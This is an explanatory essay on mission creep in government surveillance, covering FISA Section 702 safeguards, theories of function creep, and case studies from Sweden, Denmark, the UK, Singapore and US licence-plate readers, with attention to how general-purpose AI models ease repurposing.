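# Mission creep in governments' use of powerful AI, and the safeguards that have limited it

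## How surveillance powers are granted and limited

A surveillance power is legal permission for a government agency to obtain information about people without their agreement, for example by intercepting calls or copying emails. A statute, or an order from the head of government, normally states what the agency may look for, whom it may watch and how it must handle the results. These terms form the agency's authority.

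What an agency is able to do is separate from what it is authorized to do. An analyst who can search a store of foreigners' emails for a terrorist can search it just as easily for a political donor, and only the agency's authority, with the people and systems that enforce it, prevents this. Intelligence agencies are now using powerful AI models on such material. Most of the public evidence about what has kept agencies' use of new capabilities within their authority comes from the United States, and much of it concerns one power.

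That power is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Congress enacted it in 2008 to let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without individual warrants. A warrant is a judge's advance permission for a search, based on stated evidence about a particular target. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that existing court approvals remain in force until they expire. The programme therefore still operates under Section 702's rules.

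The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA Court, reviews this kind of surveillance in secret, and the government is usually the only party before it. Congress created the court in 1978, and its 11 members are federal district judges who serve part time.

Executive Order 12333, a presidential order, covers intelligence collection outside FISA. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, says that, roughly, Section 702 of FISA applies when agencies collect inside the United States or from an American company, and the order applies when they collect abroad. The order lets agencies collect abroad in bulk, without naming a target, and no court supervises them. *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, a July 2026 Just Security analysis that argues for stricter law, gives the example of SOMALGET, a National Security Agency (NSA) programme that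 recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days.

### Before collection

Section 702 grew out of a surveillance programme that Congress had never authorised. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly ordered electronic surveillance to prevent further attacks. Concern about the lack of authorisation led to a temporary law in 2007 and to Section 702 in 2008. This history appears in the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). The federal watchdog's staff wrote the report, and no quorum of its board voted on it.

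The statute's stated purpose is foreign intelligence, which it defines by a list of subjects such as terrorism, sabotage and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It also limits targets to foreigners whom the government reasonably believes to be outside the country. "U.S. persons", broadly American citizens, permanent residents and American companies, cannot be targets, wherever they are.

Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, whose office (ODNI) coordinates the American intelligence agencies, send the FISA Court certifications naming the topics on which they want to collect intelligence. The current topics are foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and, since 2025, the international drug trade. They also submit three sets of rules, for choosing targets, for searching the data, and for keeping and sharing it. The court checks whether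 the certifications and rules comply with the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court refused the government's first application for the drug certification in February 2025, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). FISA sets a higher standard for information about Americans, which must be necessary to a foreign-intelligence purpose and not merely related to one. The judge wanted that standard included in the search and retention rules of the NSA and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The government amended the rules, and the court approved them in April. The court says it has made substantive changes to every Section 702 application since 2015, but those changes concern rules, and the court does not rule on individual targets.

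Analysts at the NSA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) choose the targets. For each one, an analyst picks a "selector", typically an email address or phone number, and records the facts that suggest its user is a foreigner abroad who is likely to have information on a certified topic. In 2025 the agencies targeted an estimated 349,823 people and groups this way, up from 291,824 the year before. Eleven part-time judges could hardly weigh the evidence on that many targets a year, and Congress did not require them to. Other parts of FISA do require something close to a warrant, in which a judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. ODNI counted 606 targets under those provisions in 2025, 49 of them U.S. persons.

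The government obtains the messages by sending a directive to a company. As a further check, the company can contest the directive before the FISA Court without first handing over any data. Yahoo refused to comply with directives under the 2007 law and lost in court. A company whose name remains secret challenged a Section 702 directive in 2022, and the court modified the directive.

### Targeting a person and collecting a person's messages

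When an American emails a foreign target, the agency collects the email because the target received it. Officials call this incidental collection. It is allowed because the ban covers only targeting Americans. All three federal appeals courts that have considered the question held that the government does not need a warrant for messages it acquires this way.

Through incidental collection, the agency receives only the part of an American's correspondence that was exchanged with the target. The statute also forbids reverse targeting, which means choosing a foreigner as a pretext for reading the messages of someone inside the United States. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded from these limits in 2014, and its staff repeated in 2026, that the programme would be a relatively poor instrument for repressing dissent or monitoring activists.

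Critics reply that the volume matters and that nobody outside the government knows it. The NSA has declined to estimate how many American communications it holds. Just Security also notes that the FISA Court found "persistent and widespread" violations in the FBI's searches of the collected messages, which included searches for people arrested at protests and checks on political donors. The board makes a good argument about what enters the database, but these violations occurred when officials searched data that the NSA and FBI had already collected.

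### During use

Most collected messages go unread until someone searches for them. According to Penn CERL, a centre on ethics and the rule of law at the University of Pennsylvania, the FBI defines a query as the use of one or more terms to retrieve the contents of the bureau's unminimised Section 702 data. Unminimised data is raw material that no one has yet assessed for intelligence value or for whether the agency may keep it.

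A U.S.-person query is a search of this material for an American's communications, usually by name, phone number or email address. The government treats a query as a lesser step than collection because it adds nothing to the database. But the query may matter more to the American, because that is when an official sets out to find that person's messages. Some members of Congress want to require a warrant for these queries.

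Under the existing rules, an analyst running a query must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts that make a useful result reasonably likely, and frame the search to avoid pulling in unnecessary material. Systems must record every U.S.-person query term. Access also differs by agency. The FBI, which is both a police force and a security service, receives raw data from only about 3% of Section 702 targets, those relevant to its open national security investigations.

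Minimisation rules govern how agencies handle information about people who were not the target. Agencies must generally delete unreviewed information about Americans after five years, unless a senior official determines in writing that it serves an authorised intelligence need. When an agency circulates a report, it normally replaces an American's name with a phrase such as "a U.S. person". A reader who needs the name must ask for it on the record and give a reason.

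The NSA revealed 24,487 American identities at other agencies' request in 2025, nearly double the 12,873 of 2024. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report about foreign hackers targeting American infrastructure. The identities in that report presumably belonged to intended victims. Changes in this count are therefore weak evidence of either misuse or restraint.

Congress also included an exception for evidence of a crime in FISA's minimisation requirements. The rules must let agencies keep and share such evidence for law enforcement purposes. An agency can therefore collect a message to learn about a foreign government and, if the message contains evidence of a crime, pass it to a prosecutor without exceeding its authority.

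Data collected under Executive Order 12333 go through similar stages under looser rules. The rules limit retention and searches and provide for masking names, but the executive branch both writes them and supervises compliance. Just Security notes that the FBI has no specific rules for searching these data for Americans' information, only a general instruction that its activities serve a valid purpose and comply with the law.

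### After use

Department of Justice lawyers review each NSA targeting decision after it is made. The government must report every violation it identifies to the FISA Court and to Congress, and the court can order remedies or restrict the programme. Typical remedies include deleting data, recalling reports and retraining staff. Oversight bodies outside the agency's chain of command, such as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, carry out inspections and publish their findings. The government also releases annual statistics and redacted court opinions to the public.

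Reviewers can examine a decision that left a record, and both targeting decisions and U.S.-person search terms leave one by design. But good compliance in targeting is little evidence of good compliance in searches. For the period from mid-2021 to late 2024, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff put compliance with the targeting rules at 99.82% or better for the NSA and 99.96% or better for the FBI. Those rates compare the number of errors with the number of selectors under collection, and they exclude searches. Many of the violations before 2023 were improper FBI searches, including in some of the years when the targeting rates were close to 100%.

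### The power itself

The remaining safeguards determine whether a power exists and how far it reaches. A sunset clause ends the power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Congress included one in Section 702 from the start and renewed the provision in 2012, 2018 and 2024, amending it the last two times. A statutory ban excludes a practice from the power, as the ban on reverse targeting does.

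A sunset clause is less precise than a query rule, because when it takes effect it ends the uses nobody objected to along with the ones people did. But it also requires elected legislators to decide whether to renew the authority, and they can change it, whereas a court or an auditor can only apply it. Executive Order 12333 has no expiry date, and Congress rarely debates the programmes that run under it.

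### What a frontier AI model is

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Frontier AI is the most capable part of that class at a given time. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) places it at or near the state of the art. The boundary of frontier AI therefore changes over time, and computing power alone does not determine it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) treats a model's tools, permissions and operating environment as factors that also shift the boundary. For example, a chat model can do considerably more once an agency connects it to a database and lets it run searches.

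A language model's breadth comes from its training. Developers have it predict the next word across an enormous body of text, without labelling the examples for any particular task. Predicting well requires many skills. A model has to learn some translation to continue a document that gives each paragraph in Arabic and then in English, and some summarising to predict an article's abstract. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, so users can set tasks in ordinary words. The same model can translate an intercepted message, summarise a thousand others, find the ones that discuss a subject without naming it, and suggest how the senders know each other. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a study of British practice by the campaign group Privacy International, quotes a 2024 statement in which the then heads of the CIA and Britain's MI6 described using AI for work ranging from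 summarising to finding key information in "a sea of data".

Older tools did one job each. A number-plate reader cannot summarise emails, so an agency that wanted summaries had to buy or build another tool, which gave a lawyer or a budget committee an occasion to ask what it was for. This narrowness probably worked as a safeguard, though nobody designed it as one. An agency with a general-purpose model can start a new task by typing a different instruction, so the lawyer or committee may never have an occasion to ask what the task is for.

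The companies that build these models can try to set their own limits when they negotiate contracts, including by ruling out uses that the law allows. Under Section 702, by contrast, a phone or email company that challenged a directive in court had to argue that the government had exceeded the law.

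## What counts as mission creep

Mission creep is the spread of a capability or power beyond its authorised uses. Scholars of technology usually call it "function creep". The Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops noted in *The concept of function creep* (2021) that hundreds of publications a year criticised something as function creep, yet nobody had written a paper about the concept itself.

### Koops's definition

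Koops defines function creep as a change in a data-processing system's "proper activity" that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable". A system's proper activity is the job people set it up to do, which is usually much less than it can do. For example, a toll camera may capture the driver's face, but its proper activity is charging for use of the road.

A transformative change alters the kind of thing the system does. For example, using toll cameras to follow a particular driver is transformative, but putting them on twice as many roads is not. The change is imperceptible if each step looks like more of the same, so that people don't notice when the activity becomes a different one. It is contestable because people would have argued about it if they had noticed.

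Innovation also transforms systems, but in creep, according to Koops, people have not sufficiently acknowledged that the change is transformative and so needs discussion. Koops notes that the word "creep" suggests slowness, invisibility and stealth. Calling a change creep is therefore a complaint about how it came about as well as about the change itself. Critics can make that complaint before anyone knows whether the new use does harm, and showing that the new use works doesn't fully answer it.

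The weak point of the definition is the word "proper". Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, argues that people build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, so creep is normal for them, and that whoever holds power decides which purpose is proper. Government powers partly avoid this problem because a statute or order states their purpose in writing, but some of these statements are vague. An observer can compare a Section 702 search with a list of foreign-intelligence subjects, whereas the FBI's general instruction for searches under Executive Order 12333 is so loose that hardly any search would count as creep. When a power is vague, a lack of recorded creep is poor evidence that officials have used it with restraint.

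### Three ways a power widens

In *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi describes three ways Swedish surveillance powers grew. Legislators extended them to new people and purposes, which is function creep in the usual sense. Technology changed what existing powers could reveal, which Naarttijärvi calls altered affordances (an affordance is something a tool lets its user do). Legislators also weakened the safeguards while leaving the purpose largely unchanged.

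A 1973 Swedish law allowed preventive surveillance of suspected members of terrorist organisations whom Sweden wanted to deport but could not, because of the danger they would face on return. The surveillance could include phone tapping with a court order. The law usually applied to no more than three people a year, and legislators accepted this departure from normal legal standards only because the group was so small. After the murder of Prime Minister Olof Palme in 1986, a parliamentary committee considered extending the measures to Swedish citizens and concluded that further exceptions were "out of the question".

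In 2007 Sweden gave its Security Service wider powers of preventive surveillance against terrorism and certain other national security crimes. The government argued that this was not a major change, since the rules for deportees already existed. A 2012 law then gave law enforcement agencies access to stored communications metadata, the records of who contacted whom, when and from where. The agencies had to show only that the data could be particularly important in dealing with crimes that carried two years or more in prison, and did not need a specific level of suspicion. They also approved their own requests until 2019, when Sweden gave that decision to prosecutors in response to a ruling by the EU's highest court.

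A power can also grow while its legal description stays the same, as has happened with access to metadata. In the 1960s metadata meant the numbers someone had called from a landline, but now it can show where a person's phone was from minute to minute. Naarttijärvi found that Swedish legislators kept treating it as much less sensitive than the content of calls, and reused the old privacy analysis almost word for word.

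The 2007 law required "particular reasons to assume" that a specific person would commit a serious crime. Its drafters presented this individual test as a safeguard missing from the 1973 law. An evaluation found the test hard to meet, partly because evidence that strong would usually justify a criminal investigation. In 2015 legislators replaced it with a test of "significant risk", and set an even lower threshold for people who belonged to or supported a dangerous organisation. Naarttijärvi distinguishes such rollbacks from mission creep because the purpose stays much the same. They still widen an agency's authority, which is defined partly by the conditions on using its powers.

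Sweden made these legal changes by public statute, so if Naarttijärvi is right that the government played down how much was changing, mission creep does not require secrecy. That is one critic's reading of the legislative record, and a defender could answer that parliament knew what it was voting for. But the claim that the 2007 law was nothing exceptional is hard to reconcile with a committee's conclusion, some twenty years earlier, that a similar step was out of the question.

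### Abuse, open extension, secret reinterpretation and planned expansion

An official who breaks the rules for private reasons commits an individual abuse. The agency has not taken up a new use, and it can discipline the official without changing how it works. The distinction is less clear when supervisors know and do nothing, or when colleagues copy the practice until it becomes routine, because the agency itself is then using the power differently.

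In an open legislative extension, lawmakers recognise a use as new, debate it and authorise it. American states passed laws giving police access to prescription databases that were created for prescribers, and *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes this as function creep. Under Koops's definition, the explicit laws count against that label, unless legislators passed them without acknowledging how different a police database is from a medical one.

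Secret reinterpretation, in which government lawyers decide that an existing authority already covers a new use and do not tell the public, is a form of mission creep. A decision hidden from the legislature and the public gives them no more chance to object than if no decision had been made. The change need not be gradual, because a single memo can make it. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) summarises Koops's concept as gradual expansion "without an explicit decision", which would exclude such a memo because it is an explicit decision, but Koops's own wording fits the case better.

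In planned expansion, the agency intends the wider use from the start. If it said so and the legislature approved the later stages, there is no mission creep. If it obtained the power by describing a narrow purpose and then carried out a wider plan, the use has still spread beyond the authority, but "creep" is too mild a word for deception. The reason for the spread is also different, because the agency wanted the new use before it had the tool.

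### When a capability drives the expansion

Expansion is capability-driven if it happens mainly because a tool has made a new use possible or cheap. Showing that creep took place does not show that the tool was the main cause. Koops relates function creep to an older idea in the philosophy of technology, "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. An agency that would have expanded anyway, because of an attack, a budget cut or a minister's order, has not adjusted its ends in this way.

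The Swedish law of 2007 looks driven by crisis. Phone tapping was already decades old, but the attacks in New York, Madrid and London were new. The American prescription databases are closer to a political case, since the data stayed the same and legislators decided to let the police use it.

Budget pressure is harder to separate from capability as a cause, because a cheap tool matters most to an agency that is short of money. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which governments under pressure to cut costs or delays adopt more AI, and may do so faster than they build safeguards, even when they act in good faith. If the budget is the main cause, expansion should follow cuts and backlogs, and well-funded agencies with the same tool should expand its use less. If capability is the main cause, new uses should appear soon after the tool arrives, even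 in agencies with no emergency or shortage. Internal documents could also show whether the idea for a new use began with a minister or with an analyst trying out the software.

Denmark's DNA database shows how the causes can combine. *Reassembling surveillance creep* (Bøge and Lauritsen, 2017) reports that parliament set up the database in 2000 for crimes such as homicide and sexual assault, and that police could not register burglars in it. That autumn, police on the island of Bornholm began collecting cigarette butts and drink bottles from break-ins because they had a burglary problem. A new technique could produce a profile from traces of saliva, while an older one had needed visible blood or semen. The police also found a loophole that let them store DNA from any crime scene as long as they had not identified the person it came from. By 2004, these unidentified burglary profiles far outnumbered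 all the others combined.

Bøge and Lauritsen use the case to argue that surveillance technology does not spread on its own, because people have to take it up and fit it to their purposes. That seems right, but it doesn't rule out a capability-driven account. The Bornholm police could not have done this without the new technique, however many burglaries they had. Police in Copenhagen soon used the same method against cannabis dealers, which suggests that the capability mattered more than any one local problem.

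### Four invented cases

*Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* proposes that courts assess a repurposed system by examining its original legal basis, the nature of the new use, whether a statute authorises that use, the limits on access, the effect on people's rights and the oversight. Much the same questions help with the cases below.

Suppose a government has a counter-terrorism tool that traces money between bank accounts, and the legislature extends it to fraud. The bill's sponsors say plainly that the tool will now apply to a much larger group of people suspected of less serious crimes. The change is transformative, but it is not mission creep, because the legislators have acknowledged it and made the decision themselves. It may still be a bad law. If the sponsors had called the bill a technical update, the change would be mission creep.

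**An officer looks up a former partner.** This is abuse rather than mission creep. Koops's definition requires a change in the database's proper activity, and the officer has broken the rules, perhaps seriously, without changing that activity.

**A software update adds face search to existing cameras.** A town put up cameras so that police could watch the footage after a theft. After the update, an officer can upload a photograph and find every place where that person appeared on camera. This is mission creep once the police start using the feature without a new decision. It counts because the cameras now serve a different kind of use and nobody notices the change, since the cameras are the same and the update looks like maintenance.

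A similar capability can arise without anyone designing it. Nguyen, Stoykova and Arazo (2025), in *Emergent AI Surveillance*, trained image-search models on collections of objects that contained no people. The models could still match pictures of the same person, scoring up to 87.2% on a standard measure of retrieval accuracy. Two countermeasures together cut accuracy on people to below 2% but also lowered accuracy on objects by 8 to 12 percentage points, and users could partly get round them by searching for a cropped part of the body or a piece of clothing. A police force that bought "object search" in good faith could therefore find that the software can also track people.

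An agency licensed to use a model only for translation engages in mission creep when it asks the model to rank protesters by influence. The ranking goes beyond showing the agency what protesters wrote and tells it whom to watch. Because the agency itself made the request, one analyst's misconduct does not explain it.

The tool would look the same after the change, since the analyst would only have typed a different instruction. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, point out that a product built on a general-purpose model can look purpose-built while the underlying model keeps its full range. An agency could buy a product labelled a translator and have the ranking capability from the first day. Only the licence limits what the agency may do with it, and if the licence had allowed any lawful use, the only limit would be what the law lets the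 agency do with information about protesters.

### The objection that creep is often useful

Many good uses of a technology are unplanned. Prins (2011), in *Function creep*, calls function creep an inherent feature of innovation, though one with risks for privacy. The first burglar whom the Bornholm police caught with their new method eventually faced 44 counts of burglary and theft. In an example from Kornweitz, researchers used a health-risk scoring system in a way its designers had not intended and showed that it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. A label used to condemn all of these uses along with the surveillance of protesters would be a poor guide to policy, and an agency that had to ask the legislature about every new use would get little done.

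Mission creep is wrong because it bypasses whoever was entitled to decide on the new use. If a statute set the limit, the legislature should decide whether to move it, and if an internal rule set it, a senior official's approval may be enough. The Danish police could have asked parliament in 2000 for permission to use the database against burglary. Parliament did agree to register burglars in 2005, but by then most police districts had adopted the practice, and refusing would have meant stopping something that police relied on. Legislators who are asked that late have less of a choice, even if they would have agreed at the start.

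This reply needs a way to tell which changes require a decision. *The Continuity Trap in Data Science Health Research* offers a rule for medical data. Routine reuse within the original agreement goes ahead without review, but a qualitative change, such as giving the data to law enforcement, requires one. That rule would require a review of the face search and the protester ranking. It would probably have missed the growth of Swedish metadata, because the same kind of record became more revealing each year and no single request marked the change. A review at fixed intervals is more likely to catch such a change because it does not depend on anyone noticing a new use.

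## How authorised uses have widened in practice

Governments have used surveillance powers for new purposes, given them to more agencies, extended them to more data and added functions to existing equipment. In several of the best-known cases, the law allowed the wider use from the start, although officials had described the power more narrowly. Critics often call these cases mission creep, but some are better explained by how legislators drafted and described the powers than by agencies exceeding them.

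### New purposes

When American police search a home under an ordinary warrant, they must leave a copy of it and a list of what they took. A delayed-notice warrant, often called a "sneak and peek" warrant, lets them search while nobody is home and tell the occupant weeks or months later. Congress wrote this kind of warrant into federal law in Section 213 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed soon after the attacks of September 2001. A judge must still find probable cause and also have reason to believe that immediate notice would do harm, such as by endangering a witness or prompting a suspect to flee.

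Officials presented the Patriot Act as a response to terrorism, but investigators have used the delayed-notice warrants in Section 213 mainly against drugs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act at 20* (2021), courts issued close to 20,000 of these warrants in the 2020 fiscal year. More than 70% were for drug cases, and investigators used them in fewer than 250 terrorism investigations. The digital rights group EFF argued from similar figures in 2014 that police had turned an exceptional power into a routine one.

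Congress began requiring yearly counts of delayed-notice searches when it renewed the Patriot Act. *The Rapid Rise of Delayed Notice Searches* (Witmer-Rich, 2014) compiles the figures up to 2012. Later figures appear in the U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2018* and *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023*.

| Fiscal year | Warrants issued | Share for drug cases | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
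| 2006 | about 174 | 75% | Witmer-Rich |
| 2012 | 5,601 | 77% | Witmer-Rich |
| 2018 | 15,987 | 72% | U.S. Courts |
| 2020 | close to 20,000 | more than 70% | Congressional Research Service |
| 2023 | 16,914 | 72% | U.S. Courts |

The number of warrants increased greatly, but the mix of cases hardly changed. Drug cases already made up three-quarters of the total in the first year counted, and terrorism cases never exceeded 1.4% in any year up to 2012. These figures show no sign that use of the power began with terrorism and shifted to drugs.

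Delayed-notice warrants were used in drug cases before the Patriot Act. In *Delayed Notice Search Warrants* (2004), the U.S. Department of Justice argued that judges had issued such warrants for decades and that Section 213 "merely codified" the practice. The appeals court rulings it relied on concerned a methamphetamine laboratory, a cocaine factory and child pornography. The department also described its recent drug cases. In one, from March 2004, agents followed a car carrying ecstasy from the Canadian border until the driver stopped at a restaurant. They drove the car away with a duplicate key and scattered broken glass so that the driver would think a thief had taken it. They found 30,000 tablets, and police arrested more than 130 people later that month.

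Section 213 covers evidence of any federal crime, so these searches were within the agents' authority. The better complaint concerns what officials told the public. Justice Department officials and legislators had said that agents should use these searches rarely. Witmer-Rich also points out that Congress did more than write existing practice into law, because the courts had disagreed about the standard and Congress chose one of the looser versions.

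The length of the delay is a clearer example of widening. In 2001 the department asked Congress for a standard delay of 90 days. Congress refused and later set the delay at 30 days, which judges could extend. Witmer-Rich found that about half of the delays up to 2012 lasted 90 days. In 2023 judges granted 9,324 extensions, most for 90 days. Each extension was lawful, but together they brought the department close to the 90-day standard that Congress had refused.

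Even the growth in numbers is hard to interpret. Congress wanted to know how often agents secretly entered homes and businesses, but the courts count every warrant with delayed notice, including warrants to read emails or track a phone. Agents used to do much of that with court orders that were easier to get and were not counted. Then some judges began to insist on warrants for phone tracking, and in December 2010 a federal appeals court required them for emails. When agents switched to warrants, the count rose even if they searched no more often than before. Some of the increase may therefore reflect stronger protection, but the published figures do not separate that part from the rest.

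Judges did little to slow the growth. They refused 39 of 14,216 requests between 2006 and 2012, and 73 of 16,987 in 2023. Agents may have prepared their requests well, but a judge decides only whether the requested search meets the legal test and has no control over how many other drug investigators use the same power.

Fusion centres, offices where state and local police pool information with federal agencies and analyse it, moved beyond terrorism. States set up most of them after 2001, largely on their own initiative, and federal homeland-security grants helped to pay for them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed 58 centres for its report *Homeland Security* (2007). Most of the 43 that were operating had taken on more than counterterrorism. Only two dealt exclusively with terrorism, according to CBS News' *GAO: Local Anti-Terror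 Centers Lose Focus*.

The fusion centres expanded their mission first to "all crimes" and then to "all hazards", which includes natural disasters. The Brennan Center attributes this to the need to recruit local agencies, many of which did not think their area faced enough of a terrorist threat to justify joining. Some directors told GAO that a wider mission also made their centres easier to sustain, and 54 of the 58 centres reported difficulties with funding. Directors interviewed for the Congressional Research Service's *Fusion Centers* mentioned Hurricane Katrina in 2005 as a reason for taking on disasters.

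None of these explanations depends on a new tool. The centres had staff and databases but, in most places, very few terrorists to look for, so they found other work that would keep partners and money coming in. In a later review, the House Homeland Security Committee defended the change on security grounds, arguing that early signs of terrorism often include ordinary crime. That justifies watching for some crimes, such as thefts of explosives, but it doesn't explain why a counterterrorism office should handle hurricane response.

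Whether this was mission creep depends on whether it is judged against the states' purpose or the federal government's. State governments created the centres and were entitled to change their mission, and many did so openly in published mission statements. Federal officials had paid for help against terrorism, but they accepted and defended the change.

### New users

Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (RIPA) regulates covert surveillance by public bodies, including local councils. Under the Act, councils could secretly watch a person as part of an investigation ("directed surveillance"), use informants, and obtain communications data such as phone records.

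Councils enforce many minor rules, and some used RIPA to do so. They drew criticism for watching for owners who let their dogs foul the street, and for checking whether families lived in a school's catchment area. Councils were authorised users under the Act, but the same power leads to very different surveillance when its holder handles school admissions and dog fouling rather than robbery.

The coalition government that took office in 2010 had pledged to ban councils from using RIPA powers unless a magistrate approved and the purpose was "stopping serious crime", as quoted by Hasan in Local Government Lawyer. Parliament passed the reform in 2012. According to the Home Office, it required councils in England and Wales to get a magistrate's approval for covert techniques from 1 November that year. It also limited their directed surveillance to offences that carry a maximum sentence of at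 least six months in prison, with an exception for illegal sales of alcohol and tobacco to children.

The offence threshold was probably more effective than magistrates' approval against the kinds of cases that had caused the outcry. A magistrate might have approved surveillance of a dog owner, but the threshold rules out surveillance for offences that carry only a fine, however strong the evidence. The threshold is still low for a test of "serious crime", and the 2012 reform did not apply it to informants or communications data, which at that time needed only a magistrate's approval.

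Councils have since used covert powers much less. Several have described having to go to a magistrate as a hurdle, which suggests that the reform had some effect. But councils also had less money for investigations, and a central government department took over benefit fraud cases, which had been one of the main subjects of council surveillance. The official inspectors of these powers came to worry that councils were using them too little, and encouraged councils to keep using them where the law allowed.

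### New access to existing data

Singapore introduced TraceTogether in 2020 to record which of its users had been near one another, so that health officials could warn people exposed to Covid-19. From at least the middle of that year, several ministers gave blanket assurances that officials would use the data only for contact tracing, as the opposition politician Lim (2021) reminded parliament in *Covid 19 Temporary Measures Amendment Bill*. On 4 January 2021, another member asked whether police could use the data in criminal investigations. Tan (2021), a junior home affairs minister, replied in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* that they could, because the Criminal Procedure Code let police obtain any data for an investigation, including TraceTogether data.

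The code gave a general power that covered the contact-tracing records as soon as they existed, without anyone extending the law. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister who had given some of the assurances, told parliament that he had forgotten about the code when he gave them. If so, the permitted uses could widen without anyone planning it or even noticing. Any government that creates a new database will have the same problem unless someone checks which existing powers apply to it.

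The government responded within a day, saying that police would use the data only for serious offences. On 1 February it introduced an urgent bill to make this binding, according to the digital development ministry's statement *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (MDDI, 2021). The law allows police to use contact-tracing data to investigate only seven categories of offence. These include kidnapping, rape, killings and drug trafficking that carries the death penalty, according to a summary from Smart Nation, the government's technology programme. Officials who break the rules face a fine of up to S$20,000, up to two years in prison, or both, as the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus: Singapore limits police use of TraceTogether contact-tracing data* reported.

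The new law allowed fewer uses of the data than the code did, and backed its limits with criminal penalties, but it still allowed more than ministers had promised. People had joined on the understanding that only health officials would use their data, and now murder investigators could use it too. Defending the bill in *Covid 19 Temporary Measures Amendment Bill Wrap Up Speech*, Tan said that members would surely not refuse police information that could help stop an attack. Many users might have agreed if ministers had asked them in 2020, but by February 2021 the state already held their data.

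The correction took about four weeks, compared with the 12 years between RIPA and its reform. It helped that a member of parliament had asked a direct question and received a plain answer. British councils made their decisions separately, in hundreds of places, so it took longer to see a pattern and longer still to change the law.

### New functions and wider sharing

Automated licence-plate readers photograph passing cars and record their plates. *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (Maass, 2026) explains that the system instantly compares each plate with a "hotlist" of vehicles police are looking for. It also stores the sightings, so officers can later look up where a car has been. The most prominent American supplier is Flock Safety.

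Flock lets a police department share its camera records with other departments across the country. Stanley (2025), in *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock*, calls this sharing a "giant nationwide warrantless surveillance infrastructure". In May 2025 journalists revealed that local officers were running national searches for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports people. A town might therefore buy cameras to find stolen cars and keep its own police out of immigration work, yet still supply the sighting that leads to a deportation when an officer in another state runs a search.

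Some of these searches are within the searching officer's authority. More than 2,300 police departments assist ICE, and their help can include sharing Flock data, according to Giaritelli's *Flock cameras provide ICE with new deportation tool* (2026). But *Flock Cameras* (News From The States, 2026) describes incidents in several states in which officers used the cameras for unauthorised searches, including for immigration raids and for stalking. The stalking is individual abuse, while the immigration searches come closer to mission creep because officers ran them as police work and for a federal agency's purposes.

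Stanley notes that by 2019 ICE was already using a plate-reader system from Motorola, one of Flock's competitors. A change of immigration policy in 2025 then gave the agency a reason to search far more. Flock's network let so many local cameras serve that policy at once, without each town deciding whether to take part. Neither the policy change nor the network would have produced the same result alone.

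The cameras' functions have grown as well. Flock has added an AI search tool that accepts a description in ordinary words, such as a car's colour and what is on its roof, so an officer who doesn't have a plate number can search for every car that fits. A council that approved plate readers may not realise that its police can now search this way.

States and cities have tried several limits. Illinois banned the sharing of licence plate data for immigration enforcement from January 2024. In August 2025 its secretary of state announced that an audit had found US Customs and Border Protection had access to Illinois data, and Flock paused its pilot projects with federal agencies. Although the ban had not prevented this access, it gave the state grounds to audit Flock and object to what it found. Austin, Texas, went further and let its Flock contract lapse in June 2025. Unlike a rule on sharing,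 ending collection doesn't depend on how thousands of officers elsewhere behave, but it also stops police from using the data to find stolen cars.

Opposition to Flock cameras has continued to grow, and it extends beyond the left. *The belated backlash against Flock cameras* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, welcomed it as overdue. In October 2026 Democrats in the House of Representatives demanded answers about how ICE uses licence-plate reader data, according to *Congress Presses ICE Over Unchecked ALPR Surveillance* (2026), published by DeFlock The USA, which campaigns against the cameras.

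### Do powers tend to spread?

Cases like these cannot prove that surveillance powers naturally spread, although people who warn about mission creep often treat them as proof. They became well known because the powers spread, as did other standard examples, such as the bulk collection of American phone records, the FBI's searches of Section 702 data and agencies' purchases from data brokers. When an agency uses a power for 20 years exactly as the legislature expected, there is no scandal and probably no law review article. Nobody has a full count of such powers, so the share of surveillance powers that spread could be one in ten or nine in ten.

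Well-known cases probably exaggerate how often public powers spread, but they may understate how often secret ones do. Agencies do much of their surveillance in secret, and a power that spread without anyone outside finding out would be missing from the list too. Singapore's police could have gone on using contact-tracing data unnoticed if nobody had asked about it in parliament.

To get a fair sample, researchers would choose a list of powers before looking at what became of them. The list could be every surveillance provision in the Patriot Act, with Section 213 as one entry among many, or every search power that a parliament created in a particular decade. For each power, they would record the purposes, users and data that the text allowed, and separately what its sponsors said it was for. They would also have to decide in advance how large a change counts as spreading.

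A fair comparison would have to follow every power for the same number of years. A researcher who stopped in 2000 would have counted Sweden's 1973 deportation law as a power that had not widened, but in 2007 the government cited it as a precedent for wider surveillance.

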